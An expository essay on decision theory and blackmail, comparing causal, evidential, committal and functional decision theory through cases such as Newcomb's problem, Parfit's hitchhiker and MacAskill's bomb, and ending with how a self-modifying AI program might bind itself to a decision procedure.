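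The principle seems to excuse CDT in the blackmail case. If the woman had been able to set up a free trust and show it to the man, CDT would have recommended doing so, and he would have stayed silent. The principle also answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that followers of CDT would want to stop using it. Meacham shows that if agents can bind themselves, both CDT and EDT recommend their own use, since their followers can bind themselves to do whatever another theory would recommend.

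But the excuse depends on when the blackmailer makes his forecast. Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Similarly, suppose the blackmailer predicted years ago, from a file on the woman's family, whether she would ever pay. He was probably right, and would have foreseen any trust. She can set one up today, but that cannot change his forecast. If he is going to write, the trust would raise her loss from 10 to 50, and if he isn't, it would gain her nothing. Under CDT, she should therefore not set it up, and she pays when he writes. Since she had the power to bind herself, the Binding Principle does not excuse this result. Under EDT, she should have set up the trust, because doing so would be evidence that he had foreseen a refusal.

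So the Binding Principle, which Meacham found in the work of three causal theorists, helps EDT more than CDT. It also weakens one of the best cases against EDT, a series of bets that Arntzenius devised in a later paper. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. If she follows CDT, she ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7. But a follower of EDT who could bind herself before hearing any predictions would commit to betting on the Yankees too. Under the Binding Principle, her losses therefore no longer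 count against EDT, while a causal theorist's losses to an early predictor still count against CDT.

### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham thinks the principle is implausible whichever theory it helps. An agent's options are part of her decision problem, so a version in which she can bind herself is a different problem. The woman would have been fine if she had had a trust, but that doesn't make the theory's advice any better in the situation she is in.

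He compares the principle with an earlier defence of CDT. A man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city weeks ago using a very reliable forecast. Under CDT, as soon as the man decides on one city, he has reason to prefer the other. Some philosophers answered that this instability disappears if he can perform a mixed act, such as letting a coin decide. Meacham objects that the coin changes the problem. It gives the man a 50% chance of survival, provided Death can't foresee how it will land, whereas he originally had almost no chance. Being able to randomise is desirable, but so is omniscience, and we don't ignore a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient.

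Meacham argues that appealing to the principle that "ought implies can" doesn't protect CDT, because some rules avoid the disaster without any binding. He accepts that it would be unfair to hold a bad result against one theory if every theory led unbound agents to it.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham constructs such a rule by asking what the agent would have wanted to bind herself to at the start. In a 2009 draft of *Binding and Its Consequences* he called it committal decision theory, and he renamed it "cohesive" in the published version. It gives each strategy a score:

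CoEU(CS) = Σ_w ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

- CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A decision problem consists of her current credences (how likely she thinks each possibility is), her current utilities (how much she values each one) and her available acts.
- w is a possible world, meaning one complete way things might be, and Σ_w adds up the results for all of them.
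- ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows CS. In the evidential version, this is the probability of w given that she follows CS. In the causal version, it is how likely w would be if she were to follow CS.
- iu(w) is the value she initially placed on w.

The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the problem she faces. The rule doesn't require an earlier plan or commitment, and it lets Eve stop after some large number of pieces, even though one more would always have been slightly better.

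Suppose that the blackmailer has a device that makes his threat credible, forecasts the woman's answer correctly 95% of the time, and writes only when he expects her to pay. If her strategy is to pay, he writes 95% of the time and she loses 9.5 on average. If her strategy is to refuse, he writes 5% of the time and she loses 2.5 on average. So under the evidential version of the rule, she should refuse, even though the letter has come and she will now lose 50 by refusing. If his forecasts are right with probability a, the average loss is 10a from paying and 50(1 − a) from refusing, so she should refuse if a is above 5/6, or about 83%.

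The causal version also recommends refusing if her disposition to refuse would have influenced his forecast, for example because he studied her character. If he relied on a file written before she was born, the causal version recommends paying.

The rule assumes that the woman will follow the strategy she chooses. Meacham admits that, under the rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar for the company even though she expects to start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. The rule can fail the woman in the same way before any letter comes. The strategy of refusing loses only 2.5, so under the rule she should rely on it rather than spend 3 on a trust, even if her resolve is the half-hearted kind that leaves her worse off than planning to pay.

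### Which starting credences to use

Suppose the woman begins life unsure whether a blackmailer would be a forecaster, like this one, or a man who writes to everyone and always publishes after a refusal. Compared with paying, the strategy of refusing saves her 7 on average against a forecaster but loses her 40 against the other man. Refusing therefore scores higher only if her initial credence that he is a forecaster is above 40/47, or about 85%. A woman who started at 90% should refuse and one who started at 80% should pay, even if they receive the same letter and have learned nothing else relevant.

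The rule therefore needs an account of which starting credences count. Meacham considers using the first credences the agent actually had, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, and also mentions those of an ideal person in her situation. Objective Bayesians think everyone without evidence should have the same credences, so at least one of the two women started with the wrong ones. Subjective Bayesians allow different starting credences, so both could be right. It's hard to say how common forecasting blackmailers should seem to someone who knows nothing about the world. Later evidence can reduce the disagreement, since a strategy can prescribe one answer for a woman who has read that most blackmailers are forecasters and another for a woman who has read the opposite.

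The initial utilities raise a similar problem. If the woman cared so little about her reputation when she was young that exposure would have lowered her utility by only 8, the rule requires her to refuse every blackmailer, even though exposure would now lower it by 50. Meacham offers a second version of the rule that uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been.

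### The complaint that the rule ignores what one now knows

Many people object that the woman should act on what she believes now, not on what she believed before she knew anything. Meacham replies that the rule does take account of what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different current credences. If she finds out that this man writes to everyone, then under the best strategy she pays him.

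This answers only part of the complaint. Take the woman who was initially 90% confident that a blackmailer would be a forecaster, and whose strategy is to refuse. A forecaster would write to her only one time in twenty, so receiving a letter raises her credence that the man writes to everyone from 10% to about 69%. Under the rule, she should still refuse, because a strategy of paying when a letter arrives would have attracted the forecasters. But she now thinks he is probably not a forecaster, and she knows that refusing will leave her 40 worse off than paying, whichever kind of man he is.

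Meacham answers that the objection begs the question if it assumes that the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's current credences. If the committal rule is correct, refusing is reasonable given those credences. He thinks we should believe the rule to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers. But intuitions about the blackmail case conflict, so they give the rule only weak support there. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Schwarz finds it obvious that this person should pay, since he can no longer avoid being blackmailed, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

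### Schwarz on bound agents

Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that someone who has bound herself doesn't decide anything when the time comes, because she has turned her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. If he is right, the benefits of being bound to refuse don't show that someone who isn't bound should decide to refuse.

He also has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent needs a capacity for binding, and he has defended the parallel idea about randomising, which Meacham rejects. This suggests another defence of CDT, on which the woman who pays chose correctly but lacked a capacity that an ideal agent would have. Schwarz attributes the idea about binding to Arntzenius and colleagues, though they wrote that lacking the capacity is not a deficiency in rationality. Meacham's reply to the parallel defence would apply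 here too: we want a theory that tells people like us what to do, and most of us have no device for binding ourselves.

Schwarz then asks whether people should bind themselves in advance to do well in problems they may never meet. To show that this isn't obvious, he invents Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new case, but those committed to taking one box in the original get $1,000, while those committed to taking two get $1,001,000. A commitment to taking one box in the original therefore makes people richer if they face that problem and poorer if they face Newcomb's Revenge.

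The committal rule allows for this, since it weighs every world by its initial credence, but the results can be odd. For example, a patron might give 8 to anyone he judges would give in to blackmail, and be right 95% of the time. If the woman initially thought she was as likely to meet him as to meet the forecasting blackmailer, the strategy of paying would lose 1.9 on average and refusing would lose 2.1. Under this rule, she should then pay the blackmailer because of a patron she may never meet. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that people often reward others for being trustworthy, whereas demons who reward the opposite are rare. If so, the patron should have little weight, but that is a fact about our world that the credences of someone with no evidence might not reflect.

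### What each side must say about the woman who pays

Someone who accepts the Binding Principle can say that the woman who pays is rational and unfortunate, but not that her loss was unavoidable for anyone without a device, because a woman who reliably followed the committal rule would have lost less on average. If the blackmailer made his forecast before she could have influenced it, he needs a different defence, such as the older reply that some predictors reward irrational people.

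Meacham counts such results against CDT but allows that some standard theory may still be the best overall, so he could consistently conclude that the woman should pay. Someone who adopts the committal rule has to tell her to refuse, at a certain loss of 50. Eve's case supports the rule much better than the blackmail case does. If Eve stops after ten pieces, she gives up less than a thousandth of the apple and keeps Eden, whereas the woman gives up 40 by refusing, to follow a strategy that has already failed to keep the blackmailer away.

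Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests that disputes like this are about what we should test. If we compare acts and hold everything else fixed, including the letter, paying does better by 40. If we compare theories and let the blackmailer forecast what the followers of each will do, those who refuse lose 2.5 on average and those who pay lose 9.5. Both comparisons measure causal effects, so agreeing that causal effects are what matter doesn't settle which to use.

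The Effective Altruism Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a possible compromise. It treats the reason to refuse as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory. A causal theorist could then accept that paying is better for the woman from now on, and still think she has another kind of reason to refuse. That reason is easiest to understand if she once resolved never to pay. If she had never thought about blackmail before the letter came, it is less clear what cooperating with her past self would require.

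## Refusing threats without having committed in advance

A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) can refuse a blackmailer even if she has never considered blackmail before. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such an agent doesn't need binding precommitments, because at the moment of choice she can adopt whatever disposition would have served her best. They see precommitment as a poor substitute because it takes foresight and often money, and doesn't help with unexpected dilemmas.

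If they are right, the woman with the letters would not have needed the trust, provided she had a reason to refuse even after the letter arrived and the man could foresee that she would act on it. FDT is meant to provide that reason.

### What depends on a decision

The theory rests on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, as two calculators depend on the sum they are working out. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down what her calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. A mere correlation doesn't count. If her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

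Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) go wrong by ignoring this distinction. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although giving it up doesn't protect her from cancer.

In 2010 Yudkowsky used precommitment to argue that the smoking problem differs from Newcomb's. Suppose someone offers a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) two ways to bind herself. The first would make her take only one box, and takes effect before the predictor forecasts her choice. The second would stop her from smoking, and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first offer, because it makes the million dollars much more likely, and decline the second, because it does nothing for her health.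 So a causal theorist already treats a forecast of her choice differently from a mere correlate of it, provided she can bind herself in time. Functional decision theory (FDT) extends this treatment to agents who never had the chance to bind themselves.

In symbols, let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, x what she has observed, and V the value of the outcome. Under CDT she picks the act a that maximises

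E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and under FDT she picks the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

E means expected value. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates whatever depends on it and leaves everything else unchanged.

The formulas differ in what the agent imagines changing. Under CDT, she imagines changing her physical act, so the blackmailer's forecast stays the same. Under FDT, she imagines changing the output of her decision procedure, which also changes the forecast if the graph has an arrow from the procedure to the forecast.

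The two theories also differ in how the recipient uses the letter. After reading it, a follower of CDT considers only the possibilities in which a letter came. A follower of FDT uses the letter only to identify which output she is choosing, namely her answer to a letter, and still counts the possibilities in which that answer keeps the letter from coming. The result therefore depends heavily on the graph, which the formula takes as given and which nobody yet has a general method for drawing.

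### Parfit's hitchhiker

The case that wins most people over to this way of thinking involves an offer rather than a threat. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to the driver. The driver can't enforce the bargain but can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

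Followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying once they are in the city. They can work this out in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. A follower of FDT pays. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often, someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average, while someone who wouldn't pay loses $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million dollars. The common view of that version is that she should take both boxes. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that are so sensitive to the wording of a story, and suggest that people may be reacting to the thought of betraying someone who saved their life.

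They also note that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold in the version with transparent boxes, because seeing the money makes her take both boxes and the predictor knows it. The woman with the letters might similarly pay a secretary to burn her post unread, if the man would find out about it. A follower of FDT has no use for either arrangement, since seeing the money or reading the post wouldn't change her decision.

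The hitchhiker case supports refusing blackmail less than it seems to. Gauthier's later test is whether keeping a commitment leaves the agent at least as well off as never having made it. The hitchhiker should pay under this test too, because she is alive. But the woman with the letter should give in, because her readiness to refuse has brought her nothing in this case. One can therefore think that the hitchhiker owes the $1,000 and that the woman should pay the blackmailer.

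### A blackmailer who is sometimes wrong

When a blackmailer has a credible threat and writes to the woman only if he predicts that she will pay, her better policy depends on p, the chance that he predicts correctly. Paying loses 10p on average and refusing loses 50(1 − p), so refusing is better when p exceeds 5/6. The evidential version of Meacham's rule gives this threshold, and so does FDT if his prediction depends on her decision procedure.

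| Chance that he predicts correctly | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 5/6 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.5 |

The figures are the same for a woman with a trust if he has to guess whether she has one and is right just as often. At 75%, the trust would do her more harm than good, and a follower of FDT without a trust pays. So under FDT, having a device changes neither what she should do nor, apart from its price, what she can expect to lose. Under CDT it changes both. She would set up a free trust beforehand if p were 95% and the trust would influence his guess, but without one she pays at any value of p once the letter has come.

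If the target loses d by giving in and would lose h if the threat were carried out, refusing is the better policy when p is greater than h/(h + d). When the demand is small and the threatened harm is very large, refusing is therefore better only if the forecaster is extremely accurate.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of this in their Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is $1,000 and publication costs the victim $1,000,000. They let the blackmailer make mistakes in one direction only, so that she always threatens people who would pay and sometimes also threatens people who would not. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average. Their agent refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, so she pays. (The paper prints the second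 rate as 0.011%, which would make the loss $110 and reverse the answer.)

Results like these depend on how much more likely the man is to threaten people who would pay than people who would refuse. Let r be the chance that he writes to a woman who would pay and w the chance that he writes to one who would refuse. Paying loses 10r on average and refusing loses 50w, so refusing is better only if a refuser is less than a fifth as likely to be threatened as a payer. A good record of prediction doesn't guarantee this. If 95% of people give in to blackmail, a man who writes to everybody, predicting that they will pay, is right 95% of the time. But r and w are both 1, so refusing loses five times as much as paying.

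A follower of FDT therefore pays a threatener of this kind, just as a follower of CDT does. She would also pay a ransomware gang that infects every machine it can reach, unless so many other victims reason as she does that their joint refusal would put the gang out of business. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a vote with the same structure. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to reach a polling booth, and each wins $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Ten followers of FDT who know this about one another all vote, because each sees that the others will reach the same conclusion she does, but real ransomware victims are seldom so alike.

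### Forecasts that do not follow her reasoning

Even a large gap between r and w might not be enough. A follower of FDT needs to know what the man would have done if her decision procedure had given a different answer, and his forecast might be accurate without depending on her procedure. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. A blackmailer could likewise write only to the English because they tend to pay. An Englishwoman can't change her nationality by refusing him, so on the most natural reading of FDT she should treat the pattern as a mere correlation and pay.

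MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, contrary to its motivation. Abram Demski, who defends the updateless approach and commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that taking both boxes may be right against such a crude predictor. He also suggested that the link could be partial. If a tenth of Scots take two boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, a Scot who imagines deciding differently might have to imagine that tenth deciding differently too.

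If Demski is right about crude predictors, FDT is less relevant to real blackmail than its examples suggest. Real threateners probably judge people by their wealth, occupation or past payments more often than by working through their reasoning, and against such threateners FDT will often recommend the same response as CDT.

MacAskill raises a more radical objection, that there may be no fact about whether two things run the same procedure. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two machines are doing the same sums if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative". In his view, which it is depends only on how we choose to read the symbols. Whether the blackmailer has reproduced the woman's reasoning, and so whether she should pay, would then also be a matter of interpretation.

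Demski concedes that this is a big challenge. He replies that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also require facts about which computations are running, and that Bayesians already accept probabilities that differ from one person to another. These points make the problem less peculiar to FDT, but the woman still doesn't know which arrows to draw.

### A letter that only looks like a threat

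FDT and CDT recommend the same action in one of the best-known blackmail cases. In XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015, an agent has heard a rumour that termites will cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The predictor sends the letter if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The predictor explains all this in the letter.

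A follower of EDT pays because, given that the letter has come, paying would mean that her house is sound and refusing would mean that it has termites. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If t is the chance that she has them, a policy of refusing loses $1,000,000 × t on average. A policy of paying loses the same amount plus $1,000 × (1 − t), because payers get the letter whenever their houses are sound.

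Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Under CDT, the letter would still have come and an infallible predictor would have been wrong. Under FDT, an agent with termites who was going to pay would never have received the letter.

This story doesn't strictly involve a threat, because nobody threatens to do anything to the agent if she refuses. The story counts against EDT, or at least against consulting EDT after reading the letter. An agent who used EDT to choose her policy before any letter came would refuse, so *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (Schmied, 2026) treats the case mainly as an objection to updating on the letter. Only threats that the threatener would not have made if he had expected a refusal, such as the Mechanical Blackmail, give a reason to prefer FDT to CDT.

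### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz gives an example of a threat of that kind, in which a man can escape ruin by paying $1. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, he calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". He later specified that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so a follower of FDT might receive the demand. The man is also certain that he will never be in a similar position again.

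A commenter replied that a follower of FDT would pay if the demand were small enough for the blackmailer's error rate. The formula h/(h + d) supports this. If ruin is equivalent to losing $100,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the forecasts are right more than 99.999% of the time. Schwarz answered that such a blackmailer is possible and that the victim should still pay him. Both points are correct, but few people who react to the example can be picturing an error rate below one in a hundred thousand. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence about the case in which FDT recommends refusing.

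As Greene suggested, whether followers of FDT do better than people who pay depends on whether we compare acts or theories. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime would also want to count the demands that were never made. He thinks a better test of a theory of choice is how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, though he admits he can't prove this.

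Schwarz also has a rival explanation of why people who refuse blackmail tend to prosper. Someone proud enough to prefer ruining her blackmailer to giving in will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers have reason to avoid her. He cites work on how evolution might have favoured such motives. One commenter objected that adding pride to an agent's goals to get the right behaviour blurs the difference between what she wants and how she pursues it. The woman with the letters has no such pride, so Schwarz advises her to pay.

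In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have the child.

Commenters objected that a follower of CDT faces an easier problem, since his existence isn't at stake, and that the father can't have faced quite the same choice. Schwarz answered that he had stipulated only that the son has reason to believe his father did. The blackmail case can take a similar form. Suppose the man knew nothing about the woman's own character and decided whether to write to her by recalling how her mother, another follower of FDT, had once answered him. Under FDT, the daughter should still treat her mother's answer as depending on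 the same procedure as her own, and refuse.

Schwarz also doubts that the reasoning makes sense as mathematics. A follower of FDT has to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. Mathematicians normally let anything follow from a false supposition of that kind, so the second box would contain both a million dollars and nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. Their reply is a fair reason to expect a solution but doesn't yet provide one.

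### The bomb in the left-hand box

The most widely discussed objection comes from MacAskill. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb there because the simulation chose the right box. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining all this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from what she does.

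Under CDT and EDT she pays the $100, but under FDT she chooses left and takes the bomb. If her procedure chose left on seeing a bomb there, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too, and there would have been no bomb. A policy of choosing left kills her once in a trillion trillion cases, while choosing right costs her $100 nearly every time. Choosing left is therefore the better policy unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

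MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. On this principle, an agent who is certain that the bomb is real should pay $100 rather than burn.

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compared the woman facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then complains that the bet looks foolish. He argued that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, so that we can judge their policies across all possible outcomes, including the overwhelmingly likely one in which the agent sees no bomb. This answer is consistent, but unlike the gambler, who staked her money before she lost, the woman has staked nothing yet and can still pay $100 to avoid the bomb.

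MacAskill raised a simpler worry about judging acts from an earlier standpoint. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by her earlier probabilities is to take whichever she turns out to prefer. Her new information counts here because no one chose the fillings based on a prediction about how she would use it.

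Another commenter noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, the best policy is to take that box when it is empty and pay $100 for the right-hand box when the left-hand one holds a bomb. The real agent, following this policy, takes the right-hand box and survives. The problem arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too. This solution isn't available in the blackmail case, because the man forecasts how the woman would answer a letter.

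FDT's recommendation to take the left-hand box also depends heavily on the stated error rate. Suppose the agent values her life at $10 million and began by thinking there was a small chance that such a predictor was a fraud who leaves a bomb in the left-hand box for everyone. If she put that chance at more than one in 100,000, paying the $100 is the better policy, even under FDT. Nobody could have enough evidence about a predictor to put the chance of fraud lower than that, so a follower of FDT who faced this situation in real life would very likely pay and survive.

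That makes the theory less dangerous to its followers, but it doesn't answer the objection. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, and then under FDT she should burn. By the same reasoning, the woman should lose 50 instead of 10 even when the letter has come by mistake. Anyone who rejects FDT because of the bomb case needs to explain why the woman should still refuse the blackmailer. Her refusal may help discourage blackmail, whereas choosing the bomb discourages no one, but that reason applies only if later threats depend on her answer.

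### The best person to be and the best thing to do

MacAskill traces the trouble to a confusion between asking which act is right and asking which decision procedure would serve an agent best over her life. He thinks that most of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about "winning" concern the second question. If so, FDT isn't a rival to CDT, which assesses acts. It also probably wouldn't be the best procedure. The best procedure depends on the world, and in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be better. In our world the best procedure is probably a collection of rough rules, since no human brain could carry out the calculations of any of these theories at every moment.

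MacAskill proposes using CDT to assess acts and characters separately. Paying the blackmailer can then be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who would refuse. This is close to Lewis and Parfit's position, but MacAskill avoids calling it "rational irrationality" because the disposition to refuse is rational while the act of refusing is irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the point about persecution. They claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide. A mob that burns followers of FDT is unfair in this sense because it punishes them for their method, but a blackmailer who predicts his target's answer doesn't care how the target reached it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness formally, and MacAskill thinks that doing best in an undefined class of problems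 is a weak argument for FDT. But the blackmail case seems fair on any reasonable definition, so the lack of one matters less there.

Demski denied that there is any confusion. He thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts, so a theory that recommends one thing for the agent's character and another for her conduct is mistaken. This is a new form of the bridging principle, and it is no easier to prove now than when Gauthier defended it. MacAskill's distinction shows that good results for people who refuse can't establish the principle by themselves. But it also leaves the woman with advice she can't fully follow, because she ought to be someone who refuses threats and yet ought to give in to this one.

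### What she would have to believe

Suppose the woman has never considered what she would do about blackmail. Schmied argues that FDT and ordinary thinking really differ only in cases like this, because everyone agrees that people should bind themselves or become people who reliably refuse threats when they can. His other example is an AI that someone blackmails as soon as it exists, before it can commit itself to anything. He says that many discussions of FDT go wrong by arguing about the meaning of "rational" when the disagreement is about metaphysics.

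Schmied sees three ways to make sense of refusing in such a case. There may be other branches of reality in which her refusal keeps the letter from coming. Her refusal may make the situation she seems to be in impossible, so that something else happened all along. Or she may be an abstract computation that determines what happens in the physical world, in which case reading the letter doesn't prove that anyone sent one. He is sympathetic to such ideas but thinks few people would accept them without argument.

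Yudkowsky and Soares deny that FDT requires any particular doctrine about free will or possible worlds. They consider the charge that its followers are deluded because they act as if they could control their past. They reply that a follower of CDT in a deterministic world can take only one act, and she too chooses by imagining that she takes others. Schmied answers that the follower of CDT imagines only things that would become real if she chose them. A follower of FDT who refuses the letter has to give weight to a much stranger supposition, that the letter in her hand never came.

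He quotes Soares as accepting that showing his view to be metaphysically wrong would be a valid objection, but that citing guaranteed payoffs is not. This seems a better account of the disagreement than the original paper's. Someone who thinks the letter is simply a fact will struggle to see why its absence in another scenario should cost her 40.

### Committing to everything at once

Schmied has also proposed commitment theory as a way to avoid the metaphysics. It is the source of the idea that refusing might be a kind of cooperation with one's past self. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit oneself in advance to refusing blackmail, if blackmailers would foresee it. Since no one can list all the situations of this type, Schmied suggests making a single general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to do. Someone who succeeded would act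 like a follower of FDT in almost every case she was likely to meet. She would refuse the blackmailer, pay the driver and even take the bomb.

She could do all this without believing that her refusal affects the past or that refusing is the best act once the letter has come. She would be keeping a commitment, and ordinary causal reasoning explains why she made it. Schmied thinks that people can commit themselves like this to some degree, as when someone decides in the evening to get up early and then does so despite not wanting to. He says it is an empirical question how far they could keep such commitments when their lives were at stake.

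Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests that it might not help them much, since a woman who expects to have better reason to pay can't commit herself to refusing just by deciding to. The arrival of a letter would also be evidence that her commitment hadn't worked. If she was 90% sure that she would refuse, and the man's forecasts are right 95% of the time, she should be only about 32% sure once he has written. A commitment that did hold might be better described as successful training, which is a form of self-modification.

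It is also uncertain what the commitment would be. Whether a commitment would have been good to make depends on the standpoint from which it is judged, and Meacham's rule already raised the question of which starting credences to use. Schmied leaves such details for later work.

He offers commitment theory mainly to make FDT's advice less shocking. He thinks the theory fails in the end, because a full justification for keeping the commitment would reintroduce the metaphysics, and he thinks the defenders of FDT are closer to the truth.

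Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, objected that accepting the proposal means saying that rational people should force their future selves to be irrational. Dai thinks philosophers shouldn't concede this until they have ruled out a simpler account, on which people should do what is rational at every point. Schmied answered that rationality might have two sides, choosing well and keeping commitments. Schmied also said that people who agree on what to do can argue about the deeper question afterwards. Dai feared that people won over this way would end up using the same name for different concepts.

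The concession matters most for someone who learns about commitment only after she has been threatened. A follower of FDT has the same reason to refuse whether or not she has heard of commitment theory. A causal theorist who first hears of it after receiving a blackmailer's letter has good reason to commit to refusing every later letter whose sending might depend on that commitment. But she has no reason to extend the commitment to the letter she already has, so she pays the blackmailer.

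## What self-modification adds

Schmied's general commitment is hard for a person to make, because it has to be made by force of will. A program that could edit its own code might write the commitment into that code. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask whether the designers of an AI could therefore let it find a good decision theory for itself. They answer that a program following causal decision theory (CDT) would improve itself but still pay some blackmailers.

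Self-modification is a much more general way of binding oneself than a trust or a burnt bridge. A trust covers payments from one fund, and a burnt bridge removes one line of retreat, but a new decision procedure can govern every later choice, including those nobody foresaw. Self-modification can also easily be conditional, whereas Dafoe and colleagues thought conditional commitments were hard for one party to construct. A program may need only a few extra lines of code to refuse when threatened and otherwise carry on as before.

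It is harder to say how permanent self-modification is. Burning a bridge is irreversible, and a contract lasts until the other party releases the person who signed it. Self-modification involves no second party whom a threatener could bribe, but nobody holds the agent to it either, and an agent who has rewritten herself once may be able to do so again. The change lasts mainly because she no longer wants to undo it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online encyclopedia article, gives an example of how this differs from an outside device. A follower of CDT who expects to face Newcomb's problem pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, she would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. If she had changed her way of choosing instead, she would not have wanted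 to escape her commitment.

A blackmailer can read a trust deed more easily than he can tell that someone has changed her mind. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses how an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, might make its goals visible to others. The AGI could publish its code, or rewrite the code to make its goals easier for outsiders to identify. A group of AGIs could also submit to inspection by a program that discloses only their goals.

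Miller and colleagues add that when others know an agent could have made itself honest, they will take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty. By the same reasoning, a blackmailer who knows that the woman with the letters could have modified herself to refuse, but didn't, will conclude that she would pay.

### Son of CDT

Soares and Fallenstein work out how an agent that follows CDT would modify itself. Their first example is a program that someone is about to copy, and that will then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the program can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because this will cause the copy to cooperate too and the program will get 2 instead of 1. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it leaves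 itself alone and defects, because changing its own code can no longer affect the copy's.

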